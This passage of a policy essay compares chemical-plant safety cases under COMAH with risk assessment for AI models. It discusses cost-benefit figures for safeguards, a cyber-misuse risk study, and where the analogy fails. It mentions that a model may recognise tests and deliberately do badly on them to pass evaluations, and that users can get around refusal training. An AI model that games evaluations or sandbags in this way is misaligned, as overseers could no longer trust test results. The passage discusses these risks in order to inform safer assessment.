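The calculation is more useful for choosing between safeguards. Suppose identity checks would keep out the 100 additional groups, and monitoring would bring the chance of success back down to 2 per cent. The checks would reduce the damage to $120 million, and monitoring to $90 million. Monitoring is still the better choice even if the true total is nine times higher or lower, provided the two safeguards work as well as the developer thinks.

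If the monitoring costs $20 million a year, the best estimate of its benefit, $90 million, exceeds the cost. At the bottom of the narrower range, the benefit would be only $10 million. Under COMAH's reasoning, a cost of twice the benefit would not be grossly disproportionate for a serious risk, so the developer should install the monitoring in either case. As in an offshore assessment, the developer can stop calculating once further calculation would not change the answer.

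Such figures take a lot of work to produce, as SaferAI's own study shows. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of attack. For one kind, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion. For the other eight kinds, the researchers used a language model playing five different experts. The model also assessed the attack that the human experts assessed. Its probability estimates were close to theirs, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower.

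In seven of the nine models, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The researchers recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. They published the numbers so that other experts could see precisely where they disagreed. Rushton wanted some numbers in safety reports for the same reason.

For the invented model, the developer should calculate where it has evidence and use a rougher method elsewhere. It can measure how long skilled testers take to defeat a safeguard, and count the suspicious requests it receives after release. Clymer and colleagues likewise want developers to keep estimating the risk while the model is in use, so that they can respond quickly if a safeguard weakens. The developer should estimate damage to a power grid in broad bands. If the concern is that the model might act against its users' wishes, the developer has no AI-free baseline and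 may have only a qualitative argument about control.

### Where the comparison with chemical plants fails

The sequence applies fairly well to AI systems. In all three cases the assessor could begin with the worst outcome, make pessimistic assumptions and stop when more work would not affect the decision. But AI lacks several features of a chemical site that make this sequence reliable.

**The harm from a model that millions of people can use for almost anything has no obvious maximum.** At a chemical site, the inventory limits the harm, because a tank that holds 100 tonnes of ammonia cannot release more than that. HSE's screening tool, ARICOMAH, needs such a limit to set the worst possible death toll. A developer can limit the harm from an AI system by restricting what it has access to, which is why the repair-call system was easy to assess.

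How much this matters depends on how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger. Extending HSE's assumed line, which has a slope of −1, from 1,000 deaths to a million only doubles the expected deaths per year. If the frequency fell with the square root of the number of deaths, the same extension would multiply expected deaths by 32. HSE could use past accidents to support its line, but nobody has a comparable record for AI.

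**Failure rates for AI systems are mostly missing.** An engineer can divide a plant into pumps and valves and look up how often each fails. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that a neural network does not separate into parts like this, and that a system may fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. Test scores are a poor substitute for failure rates. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, finds that 79 per cent reduce safety to a pass or fail rate. These benchmarks treat the rate as if it were a probability in real use and leave out how serious each failure would be.

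A safeguard's failure rate also means something different when an attacker is trying to cause the failure. A valve that sticks one time in 100 does so regardless of anyone's intent, but an attacker can keep trying a filter until it fails. If the filter misses one dangerous request in 100 at random, a person who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The developer needs to know how many attempts it will allow before it blocks an account, and whether the attacker can then open another account.

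A general-purpose AI model has many uses. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for such a model individually, and suggest that some safety cases may have to cover only specific applications. In the cyber field alone, Murray and colleagues found 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, from which they chose a representative set. A general-purpose model is more like a mobile drilling rig than a chemical site, because the rig's owner reassesses mainly what has changed at each new well. A developer could similarly assess a model once and have each major customer assess its own use. However, the developer might limit its safety case to the uses that are easiest to defend, a danger that Wisakanto and colleagues raise about safety cases generally.

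**Abilities change after release.** COMAH's requirement for a review before a significant modification would only partly work for AI. A chemical operator decides when to modify its plant, but users can give a released model new tools without asking its developer, and a better prompt can give it new abilities. COMAH's five-year interval between routine reviews would also be far too long. A developer would need to review its assessment within months, and sooner if someone found a new way around its safeguards.

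**A model may behave differently when someone tests it.** Physical equipment, such as a corroded pipe, does not do this. Buhl and colleagues warn that an AI system may change its behaviour to pass a test, in which case good results would be weak evidence of safety. Developers would then need to understand how the model works internally, and Buhl and colleagues judged in 2024 that developers could not yet do this. The problem is smaller for the repair-call model, because a model needs some ability to recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. It is serious for a model near or above a threshold, where the developer relies most on test results.

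### Deep assessment and unreliable numbers

These failures all get worse as models become more capable, so numbers are least reliable for the systems that most need a deep assessment. In SaferAI's cyber study, the experts' estimates of quantities spread further apart as the hypothetical model solved harder tasks. Murray and colleagues think this partly reflects real uncertainty about what such skills would mean for attacks. Estimates of probabilities did not spread further apart, so the wider spread may also be because quantities have no upper limit.

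Chemical plants have a milder form of the same problem. The ASSURANCE teams disagreed widely about how often a tank would burst, but they agreed on how much ammonia it held.

One response is that a deep assessment need not depend on reliable numbers. Under HSE's precautionary rule, an operator that faces serious and uncertain harm should adopt the measures that look reasonable instead of waiting for a better estimate. The developer of the cyber model would not need to know the yearly frequency of attacks to justify restricting access to customers it has checked, watching for misuse, releasing the model in stages and keeping the ability to withdraw it. Koessler and colleagues similarly would let estimates of risk inform a decision but not determine it, partly because a strict numerical limit would give companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

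The weakness of this response is that someone has to judge which measures look reasonable. A chemical inspector can make that judgement using decades of standards and accident reports, and even the operator of a new kind of plant can usually borrow from a similar one. AI developers have much less to draw on. Buhl and colleagues found no well-established way of building a safety case for AI, and reported that users could easily get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. They also found no established methods for supporting any of the arguments a developer would need once it can no longer argue that its system is unable to cause harm.

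That assessment dates from 2024, and the outside tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that safeguards have improved since. Still, each company largely decides for itself which safeguards to use and how good they must be. An outside reviewer can more easily check whether a developer kept its promises than whether those promises were enough.

Where nobody knows of a measure that would work, the only precaution is to hold the model back. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until its developer shows otherwise, and say that a sufficiently advanced system should stay unreleased until someone can make an adequate case for it. The offshore safety case works in the same way. Delaying release could mean losing large benefits, because it would keep the model from people who repair software as well as from criminals, and both could use it to find flaws.

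For a very capable model, a high risk estimate is therefore a good reason to add safeguards even if it may be wrong by a factor of ten, but an equally uncertain low estimate is a poor reason to leave them out. This is stricter than HSE's approach to chemical plants, where an operator with good evidence may use a calculation to justify refusing a measure. As its evidence improved, a developer could be given the same freedom.

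Good practice could also develop over time. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators use the safety cases for today's most capable models to identify what works, then write precise rules for later models of similar ability. The developer of a model near today's biological threshold might eventually be able to follow a standard, as the operator of a small fuel depot does, but the developer of the most capable model would still have no equally capable earlier system to learn from.
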